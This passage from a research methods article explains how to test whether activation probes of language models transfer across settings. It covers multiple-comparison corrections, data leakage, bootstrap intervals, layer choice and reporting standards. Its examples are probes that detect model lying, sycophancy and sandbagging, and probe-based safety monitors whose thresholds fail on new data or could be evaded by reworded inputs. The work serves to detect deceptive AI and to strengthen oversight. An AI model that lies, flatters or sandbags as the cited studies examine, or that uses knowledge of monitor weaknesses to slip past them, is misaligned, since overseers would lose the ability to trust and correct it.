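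Testing 21 layers also raises the chance of a false positive, so Yen used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Only layer 28 remained significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.03 and 0.02. It also remained significant when the random directions matched how NQ-Swap activations vary. When they matched how the claims' own activations vary, the adjusted p-values were 0.19 and 0.15, and no layer was significant. Yen had decided in advance to conclude that most layers carry a transferable signal only if the probes beat the random directions in at least half of the layers. The probes fell far short of that threshold.

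There may still be a signal at layer 28. On claims where memory and passage did not conflict, the same probe separated remembered details from restated ones with an AUROC of only 0.665, so it wasn't simply detecting recall. But it also partly distinguished two versions of the biographies, with an AUROC of 0.76.

The high scores mean little because the classes were so easy to separate. Probes trained directly on the claims scored at least 0.96 at every layer in both comparisons, and 1.00 on a control that only separated the two versions of the biographies. When a test set is this easy, many unrelated directions will get extreme scores. Over five regenerations of the claims, the AUROC had a standard deviation of at most 0.025 at the layers Yen reported, but rerunning the experiment doesn't expose the problem because a random direction also gets a stable score.

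In Kumar's matrices, the probes for belief contradictions scored 1.00 on their own dataset at every model size. Other probes got eight scores on that dataset, four between 0.14 and 0.23 and three between 0.75 and 0.86. Arbitrary directions could produce this pattern on an easily separated dataset. Kumar didn't test random directions, so neither the apparent successes nor the inversions are firm evidence about how the model represents deception.

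### Splitting and resampling

Examples that share a source, such as a prompt, a dialogue, a pair of statements or a checkpoint, belong on the same side of the train-test split. Leakage usually inflates scores, but it can also lower them. Each NQ-Swap question comes in two versions with opposite labels. When Yen split the data row by row, many test examples had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training set, and accuracy at layer 8 was 24%. Keeping the two versions together raised it to 56%.

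Intervals need the same care. Suppose a test set has 1,000 activations, 50 from each of 20 dialogues, and scores within a dialogue have a correlation of 0.5. For an average score, the data are worth only

1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 39

independent examples, so an interval that treats every activation as independent is about five times too narrow. A bootstrap avoids this by drawing whole dialogues at random with replacement, recomputing the AUROC, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

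Cross-validation folds aren't independent, because their training data overlap. Tsatsos used eight folds, and any two shared six of their seven training groups. He warns that his intervals are too narrow by an unknown amount, and relies instead on agreement across four model families and a separate set of prompts. For a claim about new models, the number of models tested matters more than the number of prompts.

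Researchers should repeat the experiment with different random seeds, both for training the probe and for generating the model's answers. This shows whether a result is stable, though not what the probe has learned.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that a probe survived a change. Tsatsos's average change in AUROC after distillation was −0.003 for one model, but the interval ran from −0.045 to 0.039. He says the observed accuracy was similar, but that this doesn't demonstrate equivalence. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) took a stricter approach. The researchers trained probes on sycophancy, tested them on lying, and then trained the models to be less sycophantic. They had decided beforehand to treat AUROC scores as equivalent if they changed by less than 0.05.

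### Many cells and many layers

A 6×6 matrix has 30 off-diagonal cells. If none of the probes transferred and the tests were independent, there would be a 79% chance that at least one cell reached p < 0.05. The Holm correction works here too, but it needs at least 599 permutations. With 200, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, and multiplying it by 30 gives 0.15, so no cell could be significant.

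Data from the test condition should never be used to choose the layer. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took scores that predict a model's failures on altered questions and transferred them between Qwen and Gemma. When both models used Qwen's range of layers, the AUROC was 0.811 from Qwen to Gemma and 0.891 in the other direction. Selecting a range separately for each model raised these to 0.900 and 0.943. However, Gemma's range was chosen using its own past failures, and the paper acknowledges that this is not "source-only external validation".

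Choosing the layer on training data is sound, but the chosen layer may not be the one that transfers best. In Yen's experiment, average held-out accuracy on NQ-Swap was 88% at layer 20 and 82% at layer 28, but transfer scores were much higher at layer 28. Researchers can also fix the layer in advance, as the sycophancy study did by placing every probe at 85% of the model's depth. *HalluTracer* (2026) avoids the choice by averaging probe scores over all layers. In all 18 tests of truthfulness prediction, averaging beat a single layer chosen on training data, by 0.55 to 5.15 percentage points of AUROC.

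### A reporting template applied to two studies

A reader needs seven things to judge a transfer result. The table lists them and compares the deception study by Kumar with the study of truth directions by Poulis and colleagues.

| What to report | Kumar | Poulis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix, including the diagonal | Yes, for all four models | Yes, at layer 25 for four prompts |
| Number of examples of each class in each cell | Split sizes, but the counts conflict | Yes, with balanced classes |
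| What stayed fixed | Token position and the rule for choosing layers | Token position and layer |
| Interval for each cell | Not for the transfer cells | Not in the main results |
| Baselines | Text-only classifier for instructed lies only | Control prompts, but no text-only classifier in the main results |
| Error rates at a fixed threshold | Not for the transfer cells | No, only AUROC |
| Conditions tried but dropped | Sandbagging, with the reason | None mentioned |

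Kumar is unusually open about what went wrong. He fixed his predictions before collecting data, explains why the sandbagging dataset failed, and reports how many supposed lies were correct answers. His counts are less clear, because a 20% test split of 1,000 deceptive answers would contain 200, but his breakdown of real lies and correct answers lists 400.

He reports no confidence intervals, which affects how we read his scores. With 200 examples of each class, a probe whose outputs were unrelated to the labels would score between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of cases. The 27B model's score of 0.460 for transfer from instructed lies to role-play is therefore compatible with chance and is not evidence of inversion.

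Poulis and colleagues give exact counts. They also train probes at every layer, which is how they found the early-layer inversion on negated statements. Most importantly, they don't include a text-only baseline, and they acknowledge they can't rule out surface features such as length. They also split each dataset separately, so the same city could appear in the training statements for one task and the test statements for another.

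Small details of the setup also belong in the report. Yen's software at first added the beginning-of-sequence token twice, and a probe on Mistral-7B scored 0.534. Fixing this changed both the selected layer and the score.

### What each claim requires

To claim that a property is decodable in one setting, a researcher needs a control task, a text-only baseline and a good score on held-out groups. The probe doesn't have to transfer to new settings, and the researcher can refit it in each one.

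The claim that a probe has found a general direction requires fixed weights and a layer chosen without the test data. The probe should beat random directions in each test condition, and the conditions should not share an obvious shortcut. A convincing test includes cases where the shortcut and the property disagree, such as truthful answers given under an instruction to lie. A high score in one condition is not enough, nor is a high average if the probe's predictions are reversed in some conditions.

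An operator who wants a usable monitor needs only one probe, so one row of the matrix may be enough, but its columns must resemble the conditions of use. The threshold must also stay fixed. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Showing that a false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent harmless examples with no false alarms. The monitor should also beat alternatives that take less compute, including a text classifier or a direct check of the output.

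A probe can work as a monitor even if it detects only something that accompanies the property of interest. For example, a probe that responds to suspicious phrasing could be useful for detecting misuse if misuse always comes with that phrasing. But users can change their wording, so this kind of monitor needs to be tested on deliberately reworded attacks.

### Whether a full matrix is worth the cost

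Scoring every probe on every condition takes little compute, even though the number of cells grows with the square of the number of conditions. Five environments, four checkpoints and three inference setups make 60 conditions and 3,600 cells, but each condition needs only one probe and one set of activations, so there are 60 of each. With 1,000 examples per condition and 4,096 numbers per activation, scoring all 3,600 cells at one layer takes about 15 billion multiplications, which is roughly what an 8-billion-parameter model does to process two tokens.

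The checks also take little computing time. Yen needed 7 to 12 minutes on one graphics card to generate and label the claims from the altered biographies and collect their activations. The random-direction analysis took about an hour and a half on an ordinary processor. Searching many layers takes more computation and memory, so Ying and colleagues tried only every fifth layer.

Labelling data and training checkpoints take the most resources. If the labels depend on what the model does, all 60 conditions may need separate labelling, and training a new checkpoint can take far more compute than training any probe. In a large design, researchers can reasonably test only some of the conditions, provided they choose them before seeing the results and list the ones they left out.

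The objection that matrices are arbitrary is harder to answer. Nobody has a complete list of environments to sample from, and a matrix's average depends on which ones the researcher includes, which is a good reason not to treat it as a measure of how well a probe generalises. The individual cells don't have this problem, because each one records how a particular probe did on a particular test. A researcher who can run only a few tests should choose those where the suspected shortcut is most likely to fail.
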